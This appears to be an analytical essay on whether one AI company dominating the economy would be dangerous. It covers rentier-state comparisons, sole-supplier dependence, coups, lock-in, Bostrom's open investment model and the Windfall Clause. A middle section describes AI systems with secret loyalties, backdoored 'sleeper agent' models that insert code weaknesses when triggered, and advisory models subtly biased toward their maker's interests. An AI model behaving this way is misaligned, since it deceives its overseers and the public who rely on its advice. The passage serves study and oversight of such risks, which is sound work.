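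Developers can partly get around this by making better use of chips. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimated how much work AI agents could do on all the chips sold so far. In the year to mid-2026, that capacity grew faster than the chips' raw computing power, largely because newer chips suit the work better. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. If the supply of AI labour more than quadruples in a year, it could support revenue growth as fast as Anthropic's for a while, even with falling prices.

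The amount of computing power sold each quarter is growing much more slowly than Davidson's company would need to grow. It doubles once in nine months, while the company's capital would double nine times, and part of the increase comes from better chip designs rather than more factories. A software intelligence explosion could improve the designs without new machinery, but the company would still have to make the first generation of self-copying machines in factories that work at about today's speed.

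## The case against a future run by one company

Better leaders would answer only a small part of the case against a future run by one company, because most of the objections would apply even if decent people ran it. Ordinary people could lose their influence over governments, a country could lose essential services, and a single mistake could spread everywhere. The fear that insiders would use AI to seize political power is an exception because it assumes bad intentions, though one dishonest employee might be enough.

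### When nobody needs people's work

Amodei warned that people could lose their leverage over governments if the economy no longer needed their work. Workers can strike now, but a strike costs an employer little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Governments rely largely on taxes on wages, and personal income taxes and social contributions bring in roughly half of the average rich country's tax revenue. That revenue would shrink along with wages. Households can now choose which companies get their money, but they could not boycott a company if they had no income to spend.

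*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how domination by a single AI developer could break democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be catastrophic. The scenario begins when a government that badly wants economic growth and fears falling behind China exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy, privacy and intellectual property. The government also helps finance the companies, protects them from spies, and may limit competition so that it can steer the technology.

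Government backing lets these companies raise money more cheaply, and they use the money to buy other firms. Suppose a power station earns $8 million a year indefinitely. A buyer whose capital costs 8% a year can offer up to $100 million for it, while a buyer whose capital costs 5% can offer up to $160 million. Purchases like this gradually move much of the economy into companies to which the old rules barely apply, a result Carvalho calls an "AI black hole".

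Income tax revenue falls just as more people need welfare. The government has to negotiate new taxes with the AI companies, which gain a say in how it spends the money. Foreign governments are in a worse position because an American company can shift its profits to a tax haven.

Carvalho draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites accepted democracy and gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest. Riots and strikes threatened their safety and interrupted production. If production no longer needs workers, and AI surveillance makes revolt difficult, the elite has much less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology helps them suppress further unrest.

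In his most extreme case, the rich stop trading with everyone else. A family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and run its household. Nobody sells anything, so the state has no transaction to tax. GDP would not properly count the output either, so a measure of dominance based on shares of GDP would miss it.

Carvalho says that this loss of mutual dependence does not require a concentrated market. Fifty competing AI companies could make workers just as unnecessary. To that extent, his argument is against automation without safeguards, not against domination by one company. But a single company would make the problem worse. If ten companies each pay 6% of a country's taxes and one threatens to leave, the government can let it go, but it could not do the same with a single company that pays 60%.

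### The comparison with oil states

Rentier states, most of which sell oil, get little of their income from their citizens' work, so they lack the financial reason that states funded by taxes on work have to educate people and keep them healthy. Many resource-rich countries have grown more slowly and stayed poorer than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI would give every government and large company incentives similar to those of rentier states.

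Some oil-rich autocracies still provide for their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who fear revolt buy support with public services, while those who feel safe keep the money.

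Norway is the best counterexample to the comparison with oil states. It remained a democracy after discovering large amounts of oil, and its national oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Citizens of a democracy can vote whether or not they have jobs. Drago and Laine answer that Norway had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

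Drago and Laine expect the AI version of the resource curse to be stronger than the oil version. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to pump it and guard the wells. AI keeps improving and could replace both the workers and the guards. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

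Norway also had the advantage that the oil lay under its own seabed, so the state could set the terms and tax the profits at 78%. If one American company owned the best AI, at most one country would be in Norway's position, and the others would be more like countries that import oil. Norway's example is therefore a good reason to think that an established democracy could survive having a dominant AI company at home, but it is much less reassuring for other countries.

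### Depending on a sole supplier

A customer can become dependent on a supplier without noticing. Carvalho describes what economists call the hold-up problem, in which a supplier raises its price after the customer has reorganised around its product. Suppose a law firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $3 million. If hiring and training new staff would cost $5 million, returning to human staff would cost the firm $15 million in the first year. A sole supplier could charge almost that much, which is more than the $10 million a year the firm used to pay its staff.

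The supplier could also refuse service or quietly provide worse service. Carvalho points out that customers might struggle to prove that someone had handicapped or misdirected their AI agents.

Customers who see this coming can sign long fixed-price contracts or keep an open-weight model as a backup. The contracts are weaker protection than they look, because a court would have to enforce them against a company its own country depended on. As for open models, Carvalho himself considers a future in which AGI is cheap enough for small organisations to run on their own computers, so threatening to cut them off would not work. He thought this had become more likely after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Even then, he warns, power might concentrate in the companies that build popular services on top of the models, as it did with Google and Amazon on the internet.

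A company's good intentions do not remove the danger, because a government can order it to cut off its customers, as the United States ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In July a parliamentary committee warned that British scientists could lose access to important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

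Britain's Cabinet Office then told the business department to urgently review the consequences of losing access. *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a blog post by the software company Lumenova AI, summarises the Financial Times' report on the review. One part looks at what British firms lose if they go even a few weeks without a new model that their foreign competitors are using. The other looks at whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone repairs them. The review was due to finish within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published a result.

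Losing access to a new AI model for a few weeks would do fairly little economic harm if firms could go on using older models and other companies' models. If the new model would raise Britain's output of about £3 trillion a year by 0.5%, missing four weeks of it would cost a little over £1 billion. But if one company's AI did the work behind 30% of output and nothing could replace it, four weeks without it would cost about £70 billion, not counting the damage to everything that relies on that work.

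Britain would find it hard to replace American AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* puts Britain's share of the world's AI computing capacity at around 4%, with only about 0.1% under British control. A data centre in Britain offers little protection if a foreign company decides who may use it. The IMF reports that British electricity is the most expensive in the G7 and that some data centres wait up to five years for a grid connection. OpenAI paused a British data-centre project, citing energy costs and regulation.

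A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would help against another order like the one in June, if Washington honored it. It would help less against a company that had become more powerful than its own government.

Having several suppliers would also help, unless they were all American, because one US government order could cover them all. So Britain's experience is evidence about depending on one country at least as much as about depending on one company. A sole supplier would combine the two dangers, because customers would have nowhere else to go if either the company or its government turned against them.

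### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with power grabs because the people who attempted them in the past needed others' cooperation. In August 1991, for example, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. 80,000 Hours shares Anthropic's concern and points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Many people in an undertaking that large can object, resign or talk to a journalist. A few people with an AI workforce of the same size would not have to persuade anyone else to cooperate.

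Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three dangers. An institution might build AI systems that obey whoever leads it, even when the orders are illegal. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. If one developer were well ahead of all others, the people who ran it would have such access from the start.

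An AI system with a secret loyalty would behave normally while working for a particular person or group, as a human spy does. Because developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, 80,000 Hours warns that one generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. Governments and armies might eventually install these models without knowing about the loyalty. The company's leaders might not know about it either, if a single employee or a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the training.

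Experiments show that this general sort of hidden behaviour is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a more encouraging 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed could use the model only as an ordinary customer would.

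Those results bear directly on domination by one company. If several developers are about equally advanced, they can examine each other's models with AI that is just as capable. If one company is far ahead, outsiders would have to rely on weaker tools or on that company's own AI, which might share the loyalty they were looking for.

A seizure of power seems unlikely because mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful today, has an interest in preventing one. A company can require several people to approve any change to a model's training. It can also train its AI to refuse to help seize power, as Anthropic says it does with Claude. But that refusal cannot protect against someone who secretly controls the training, so it must be combined with strict internal security and outside inspection.

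A company might also gain control without a coup. 80,000 Hours imagines a developer called Apex that holds three of the nine seats on a council overseeing American AI. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the president gives up. Those models run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased toward its interests, but nobody outside the company has AI good enough to detect this. The scenario depends on officials having no independent source of advice, but it shows why control of information could matter as much as control of soldiers.

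### Who would command the company

If a company dominated the economy, the rules for choosing its directors would matter as much as a country's constitution. Three leading developers have quite different rules.

| Company | Who chooses most or all of the directors | Their claim on profits | Main check on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
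| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | State officials who oversee charities |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | Courts, if he breaks the law or wrongs other shareholders |

Most of Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, which gives him about 61% of the votes. If the directors dismissed him, he could replace them. His control makes it clear who is responsible, but nobody inside the company can overrule him.

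The OpenAI Foundation's legal purpose is to benefit humanity. But when the current structure began in October 2025, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions for the restructuring, so elected officials have some influence, but only those from two American states.

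Anthropic's trustees depend less on the company's profits. They could use their majority on the board to replace the chief executive, even if the reason for doing so would cost investors money. That decision might not last. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned to the job within a week.

### OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him. None of the four directors who voted for the dismissal answered to investors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board. The structure was supposed to let people without a financial motive overrule the business.

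Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed the letter. Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the board left.

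The directors had given staff and the public almost no explanation, and a law firm's review later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Someone could reasonably see the outcome as a success, since hundreds of employees had stopped four people from wrecking their company. But it also showed that a board has little real power to dismiss a chief executive if the staff and the main investor prefer the chief executive and can take the business elsewhere.

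If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, they are in an even stronger position than OpenAI's staff, who had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees could help to change the rules. The trust's independence would therefore be most useful in a dispute that divides the founders or the staff.

AI could shift power toward either a company's directors or its chief executive. If a dominant company had replaced most of its employees with AI, its directors might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive because they would not have to fear a walkout. But they would have few employees to help them enforce the decision, and a chief executive who controlled the AI could ignore their vote, as Forethought warned.

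### What embedded evaluators can check

Two developers have recently let outside evaluators observe them from the inside. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

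People inside a company can learn things that no customer can. Depending on their access, they could find out whether it has a private model far better than the ones it sells, how it uses that model, and whether it follows its own safety rules. The auditing experiment suggests they would also have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty. This partly answers the worry that a developer could build a decisive lead unnoticed.

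Evaluators can report a danger but cannot order the company to act. Bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while the evaluator METR has only an agreement with Anthropic. It is also not an evaluator's job to judge whether a company has bought too many of its suppliers or whether its founders have too many votes.

Outsiders can also lose their access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not get to test new ones from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The companies may not have had a free choice, because two weeks later *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had reversed a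 decision to block British officials from testing American models. Inspectors who need permission are most likely to lose access when a company or its government has something to hide.

### Mistakes that would spread everywhere

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. An economy that ran on one company's AI would risk the same kind of accident on a much larger scale.

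Suppose each AI supplier has a 1% chance every year of a failure that stops its service for a month. With ten equal suppliers that fail independently, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that some customers lose service, but almost no chance that all of them do. With one supplier, there is a 1% chance that every customer loses service. The average loss is the same in both cases. But an economy that loses a tenth of its AI can shift work to the other nine suppliers, while one that loses all of it may not be able to keep power and food supplies running long enough to recover.

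AI suppliers do not fail independently, since they copy each other's methods and buy many of the same chips. A single company could also run several different models and introduce each update gradually. These precautions would reduce the risk of a technical failure but protect less against bad judgement, because the same few people would still decide what all the models should do.

The people who run the company would also be choosing values for everyone else. A developer has to decide how its models should treat disputed questions, such as when a doctor may help a patient to die or how much parents may control what their children read. With many developers, communities can choose between different answers and see how they turn out. If the same AI advises doctors, teachers and judges everywhere, nobody can compare its answers with another AI's, so a mistake may go unnoticed for a long time.

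### Lock-in

People have usually recovered from bad rulers and bad ideas, partly because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could prevent such recoveries. An organisation run by AI could store exact copies of the systems that embody its aims, check later systems against them and correct any drift. If it were also too strong for anyone to overthrow, it might pursue the same aims for millions of years.

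Other changes could entrench a company much sooner. Drago and Laine expect those who own a lot of capital when AI replaces human labour to keep their advantage, because capital will buy better work than any ambitious newcomer can do. They cite Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that found that large reductions in inequality came from mass warfare, revolution, pandemics and the collapse of states, and hardly ever from peaceful political choice. Even in their best case, where everyone is rich, people's influence depends on what their parents owned.

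People could also forget how to manage without the company. Carvalho imagines a student who hears that AI already beats 85% of programmers in competitions and decides not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, AI may soon beat 95% of the next generation without having improved. Companies then use it more, and students have even less reason to learn. He compares this with the fall in literacy after the end of the Western Roman Empire. There is little evidence yet of a collapse on that scale, and he acknowledges that AI currently makes many workers more productive. But a country with hardly any programmers, engineers or doctors of its own could not easily replace the company.

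Good intentions offer little protection against lock-in. In 1700 many educated and conscientious people accepted slavery. If a company run by such people had gained permanent control, it might have preserved slavery while believing it was doing right. People today probably make moral mistakes they cannot see, and leaders who feel sure of their values have less reason to let anyone overrule them later.

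A careful company could try to leave room for later change. It could revise its AI's principles regularly, as Anthropic and OpenAI already allow themselves to do, or promise to hand its power to an elected body by a set date. Some permanent rules might be welcome, such as a ban on slavery. But if nobody else could constrain the company, it would decide which rules were permanent, and it could break its promise.

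## The case for accepting a dominant company, and on what conditions

Few people who write about AI argue that one company should run most of the world's economy, but several defend parts of such a future, usually with conditions. Nick Bostrom presents, without committing to it, the argument that a developer with a clear lead could pause to make its AI safe. OpenAI once promised to help a careful rival finish first. Bostrom also gives reasons to trust a company more than a state. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expect AI to create enough wealth for everyone to live well.

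### A leader with time to stop

Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that whether competition is good depends on where the main danger lies. If AGI is basically one more useful technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If AGI might escape human control, a developer may need to pause at some critical level of ability while it builds and tests more safeguards. It will be reluctant to pause if a less careful rival is close behind.

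Suppose the safeguards for a new model take six months to complete. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival would be four months behind when it finished, while one nine months ahead would still lead by three. In autumn 2026 the public models of the three leading companies were about level, so none of them appeared able to take six months without falling behind.

Bostrom also imagines a company so far ahead that competing with it would be obviously futile. Rivals could then only do harm, by reducing the time left for safety work. He does not predict this, and he takes no position on whether one developer would be better than several.

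This argument supports a technological lead of some months, which a company could have while producing less than 1% of world output. It also assumes that the leader would use the time to be careful. If AI had made research ten times as fast, a leader that paused for six months would give up progress that would have taken five years at the old speed. The leader would therefore be most tempted to carry on when a pause was most useful, and its executives might sincerely believe that a longer lead would let them be more careful later. They would also have to know that they were ahead, which is difficult when developers keep their best models private.

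A developer with a clear lead could pause without needing others to agree. Developers could gain the same time by agreeing to slow down together, as Anthropic proposes in "Pacing the Frontier", but they would have to check that the others were complying, and one developer that stayed out could undermine the agreement.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 *Charter*, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said it would typically act when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

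Keeping the promise would have ended one race by strengthening the leader with the help of one of its main competitors. The *Charter* does not settle who would control the joint effort or receive its profits. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to deserve help. That judgement was easier to trust in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no investors expecting a return.

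OpenAI still had the *Charter* on its website in late June 2026, but the promise to step aside is missing from the principles that Altman published in April, as Euronews (2026) noticed. He wrote only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Companies could collaborate in that way and all stay in the race. In June OpenAI (2026) named the new principles, not the *Charter*, as the guide to its work. The promise therefore seems to have little influence on the company.

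OpenAI's commitment in its *Charter* to stop competing would be hard to apply now. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, several developers may be within two years of AGI. The *Charter* covers a project that gets there before OpenAI, but gives no way to decide who should stop when three companies are equally close.

### One company to supervise, and no army

A government might find one powerful company easier to supervise than ten. Bostrom points out that when a company refuses to make a product it considers harmful, a competitor may make it instead. So anyone who wants the government and the leading developer to have a large say in how AGI affects society has a reason to prefer one or very few developers.

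He also expects AI to move too fast for ordinary rule-making, as a military campaign does. Officials might instead have to meet the company's leaders regularly, post their own staff inside the company or set up a permanent oversight board. This would be simpler with one company than with ten. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and would need sixty to watch ten companies as closely.

Bostrom compares this with the defence industry. Private companies such as Lockheed Martin make most of America's advanced weapons, but the government controls them tightly. It is their main customer, it stations employees in their factories, and it can make them fill its orders first. A dominant AI company would not depend as much on the government's business. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, while a company with half of today's world output would have value added of about $64 trillion.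 Even if the government spent its whole budget there, it would be a fairly small customer. The government would also have no comparable company against which to check this one's claims.

Another defence of a dominant company is that a state with the same AI would be worse. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He does not conclude that companies are safe, and in his January essay he counted them among those who might seize power. Bostrom compares states and companies more directly. Only a handful of people in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after President Roosevelt died. A company is more exposed to courts, journalists and investors. Bostrom thinks that if a company has the AI and the state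 has the army, each may be able to block the other.

That balance would last only while each side needed the other. A company that could build millions of robots could also build weapons, and a government that needed the company's AI to run its army might not be able to use that army against the company.

### Enough for everyone

Many people care more about how well they live than about who is richest. If world output grew tenfold and a household's share fell by half, the household would still have five times as much as before. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported that Musk wants the federal government to send people "universal HIGH INCOME" cheques. Altman, who long favoured a universal basic income, now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum of money.

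Bostrom gives an extreme case in which AI lets people settle space and one slightly generous person ends up owning 1,000 galaxies. If that person gave away 0.1%, or one galaxy, everybody now alive could have about ten solar systems. For most purposes, it would hardly matter that the donor still had 999.

He then lists reasons not to rely on this. The resources may not be available, and generous people might become less generous once they were extremely rich. Some things people want, such as high status or more influence than their neighbours, remain limited however rich the world becomes. And a government that feared being left behind would find little reassurance in a possible future gift, so it might still do something desperate.

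Even a very large gift leaves the recipient dependent on the giver, and people whose work nobody needs could not threaten to strike if the gifts stopped. Universal basic compute has the same weakness if it all comes from one company's data centres. That company could end a household's income as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June. Amodei fears that the economy could get stuck on what he calls the "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where growth is easy but sharing the gains is hard. He also thinks people ultimately need purpose and agency more than income, and that government policy cannot meet that need directly.

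### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom's proposal would give people outside the company a share of ownership instead of an allowance. In the open global investment model, one or more ordinary corporations develop AGI, and people, funds and governments all over the world can buy their shares. The host government sets safety rules, and the companies have stronger internal governance than usual. Legal and practical barriers make it hard for any government to seize them. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect and intends it for the years before full superintelligence. In June 2025, he thought the world was already fairly close to this model.

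In the single-company version, which he calls OGI-1, the government would deliberately help one company dominate AGI development. This company, AGI Corp, might receive subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory exemptions. The government could restrict competitors' access to advanced chips, let AGI Corp buy those competitors without antitrust action, or refuse to license anyone else. Foreign governments, including those hostile to the United States, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities with a duty to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of the company. The American government could still ban unsafe products or halt development until the company met its safety standards.

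Bostrom relies on shares partly because property law already exists and powerful people already have reasons to defend it. A senator, a pension fund and a Gulf state that owned parts of AGI Corp would all lose if somebody confiscated the company. A rival country that could share in the profits and votes might also race a little less hard. Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own projects for now, since the United States might refuse to sell it the best AI. But he thinks China would have even more reason to keep them if the American project belonged to the government or to a privately held company.

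Investors would need to believe that the host government would not seize the company once it became very valuable. Bostrom suggests treaties and public pledges against nationalisation and confiscatory taxes, and spreading data centres across several countries. He also suggests that several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to AGI Corp's data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down.

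These protections undermine one reason for trusting a company more than a state. Forethought considered a private company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world because its government could seize it. Under OGI-1, the government would remove the company's competitors and then make it harder for itself to take control of the company in an emergency. It could still regulate the company, but a company that it could not easily take over would have less reason to obey.

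### Compared with nationalisation

Bostrom disputes the common assumption that a government project would be fairer than a private one. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, he argues, so if the United States nationalised AGI, the other 95.8% would have no share in it. He compares the two kinds of project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

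If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment would therefore be very unequal, but slightly less so than nationalisation. Taxes on dividends and share gains in many countries would spread the money further.

Within the United States, however, a nationalised project would spread ownership more evenly than AGI Corp, at least in theory, because an American with no savings would own as much of the project as a billionaire but no shares in AGI Corp. Bostrom doubts that a national project would stay under democratic control, and if it did not, ordinary Americans might have no influence over it either.

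### A household, a poor country and a founder

Suppose AGI Corp is worth $10 trillion when it first sells shares. Years later, world output has reached $400 trillion a year. AGI Corp produces half of it and pays its entire yearly profit of $100 trillion to shareholders. Every dollar invested at the start now brings in $10 a year before tax.

Bostrom suggests that shares might come in three classes, A, B and C, with equal rights to profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, respectively. Anyone could buy Class A, citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B, and Class C could go to founders and other important parties. Suppose 90% of the shares are Class A, 9% are Class B and 1% are Class C, and one founder owns all of Class C.

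| Owner | First investment | Yearly income | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | $5,000 in Class A | $50,000 | 5 in 10 billion | 4 in 100 billion |
| Poor country of 20 million people | $1 billion in Class B | $10 billion, or $500 a person | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Founder | $100 billion in Class C | $1 trillion | 1% | 85% |

The household can live on its shares. In the poor country, an extra $500 a year would be a large rise for someone who earned $1,000. Both own what they have, so they are safer than people who depend on gifts. But the founder's stake is 20 million times the household's, and the founder can outvote everyone else combined. A household that started with no savings gets nothing unless a government, charity or other institution bought shares for it.

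Concentrated votes also reverse Bostrom's comparison with nationalisation. If one person has 85% of the votes and the rest are spread as unevenly as share ownership is today, the Gini coefficient for votes is about 0.99, a more unequal distribution than the 0.96 for a nationalised project with equal citizens. Bostrom says his voting numbers are only illustrations and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed. His claim that open investment spreads influence depends on that wide distribution.

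Companies have so far been more willing to share profits than votes. Anyone who can buy American shares can now own part of Anthropic, which was not true when Bostrom wrote, but its founders and its trust still hold the deciding votes. Meta's shareholders have been in a similar position for years.

### The Windfall Clause

We can use the same $100 trillion profit to calculate how much other arrangements would share, assuming 340 million Americans and a world population of 8.2 billion.

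| Arrangement | Yearly amount | Recipients | Amount per person | Votes given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | $37.2 trillion | Everyone | $4,500 | None |
| 20% tax on profits | $20 trillion | Americans | $59,000 | None |
| Public fund with 5% of the shares | $5 trillion | Americans | $15,000 | 5% at most, if votes match shares |
| Public fund with 50% of the shares | $50 trillion | Americans | $147,000 | Half, if votes match shares |
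| Founder with 1% of the shares gives away 80% of the income | $0.8 trillion | Everyone | $98 | None |

Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, a developer gives away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output. It gives away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. Because each rate applies only to the profits in its own bracket, as with income tax, the developer always gains by earning more.

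Their own example is a company that makes $5 trillion in profit when world output is $268 trillion. The first $268 billion is exempt. The company owes 1% of the next $2.41 trillion, or $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. It gives away $488 billion in total, slightly less than a tenth of its profit. AGI Corp is far larger relative to the world economy, so it pays mostly at the top rate and gives away more than a third of its profit.

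Developers would have to sign before anyone was close to such profits, while a promise to give away part of an unlikely fortune still costs little. For a company with a 1% chance of making the $5 trillion, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost at $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Signing early also matters legally, because American courts judge directors by what was reasonable when they decided. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 that later earned him more than $5 billion before tax, but nobody could have known that at the time.

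A company can still abandon an early promise when keeping it becomes expensive. OpenAI made a similar commitment when it capped investors' returns, and it removed the cap after becoming extremely valuable. The Windfall Clause would be a contract, which is harder to escape than a company's own rules, but someone would have to enforce it in court against a company richer than most countries. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause alone probably could not stop a company from deliberately breaking it.

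A company could also keep its reported profit low. Compute costs, for example, were the main reason for Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that kept spending its income on research could grow very large before it owed anything, and the clause would give outsiders no vote on that spending.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall, but they argue that a few companies can adopt the clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can be spent abroad, as tax revenue rarely is. In the example above, someone in a poor country gets $4,500 a year from the clause and nothing from a 20% tax that the United States spends at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way and reports the concern that taxes might not be enough if a few AI labs earned monopoly profits.

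### Taxes

The main developers say they would accept higher taxes in some circumstances. Amodei suggests paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework that accompanied his essay, Anthropic says that unprecedented unemployment would require new sources of tax revenue, though it is less certain about the right answers. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, and has acknowledged that the gains from AI may concentrate in companies like itself.

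In his January essay, Amodei gave billionaires a practical reason to support a well-designed tax, warning that they would otherwise get a bad one designed by a mob. That threat depends on the public still having some power over the rich, which it might lose if the economy no longer needed people's work.

A tax is easier to enforce than a private promise because a government can seize the property of a company that refuses to pay. But Bostrom's measures to protect AGI Corp from expropriation would also protect it from tax collectors, and his pledge against confiscatory taxes might rule out a rate as high as the 78% Norway charges on oil. Governments that wanted both his model and high taxes would have to agree on the rates before investors bought shares. Bostrom also notes that most of the company's taxes would go to the country where it is incorporated. Other countries could tax their own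 citizens' dividends, but that would raise little where few people owned shares.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens, including those who could not afford any. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026 in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and described the paper's proposals as ideas to start a conversation. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* gives the reasoning. If machines do more of the work, wealth will go mostly to whoever owns the machines, so the way to share it is to spread ownership. OpenAI's June policy agenda mentions public wealth funds but gives no size for one.

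OpenAI then made a more specific offer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that the company was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its shares. President Trump had been discussing voluntary government stakes in AI companies with the industry. In late August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had published no details.

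Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much and would make it compulsory. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. At June's share prices the fund would have been worth about $7 trillion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give every American just over $1,000 annually. Companies such as Google and Meta would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses, so that the public received shares in the AI business itself.

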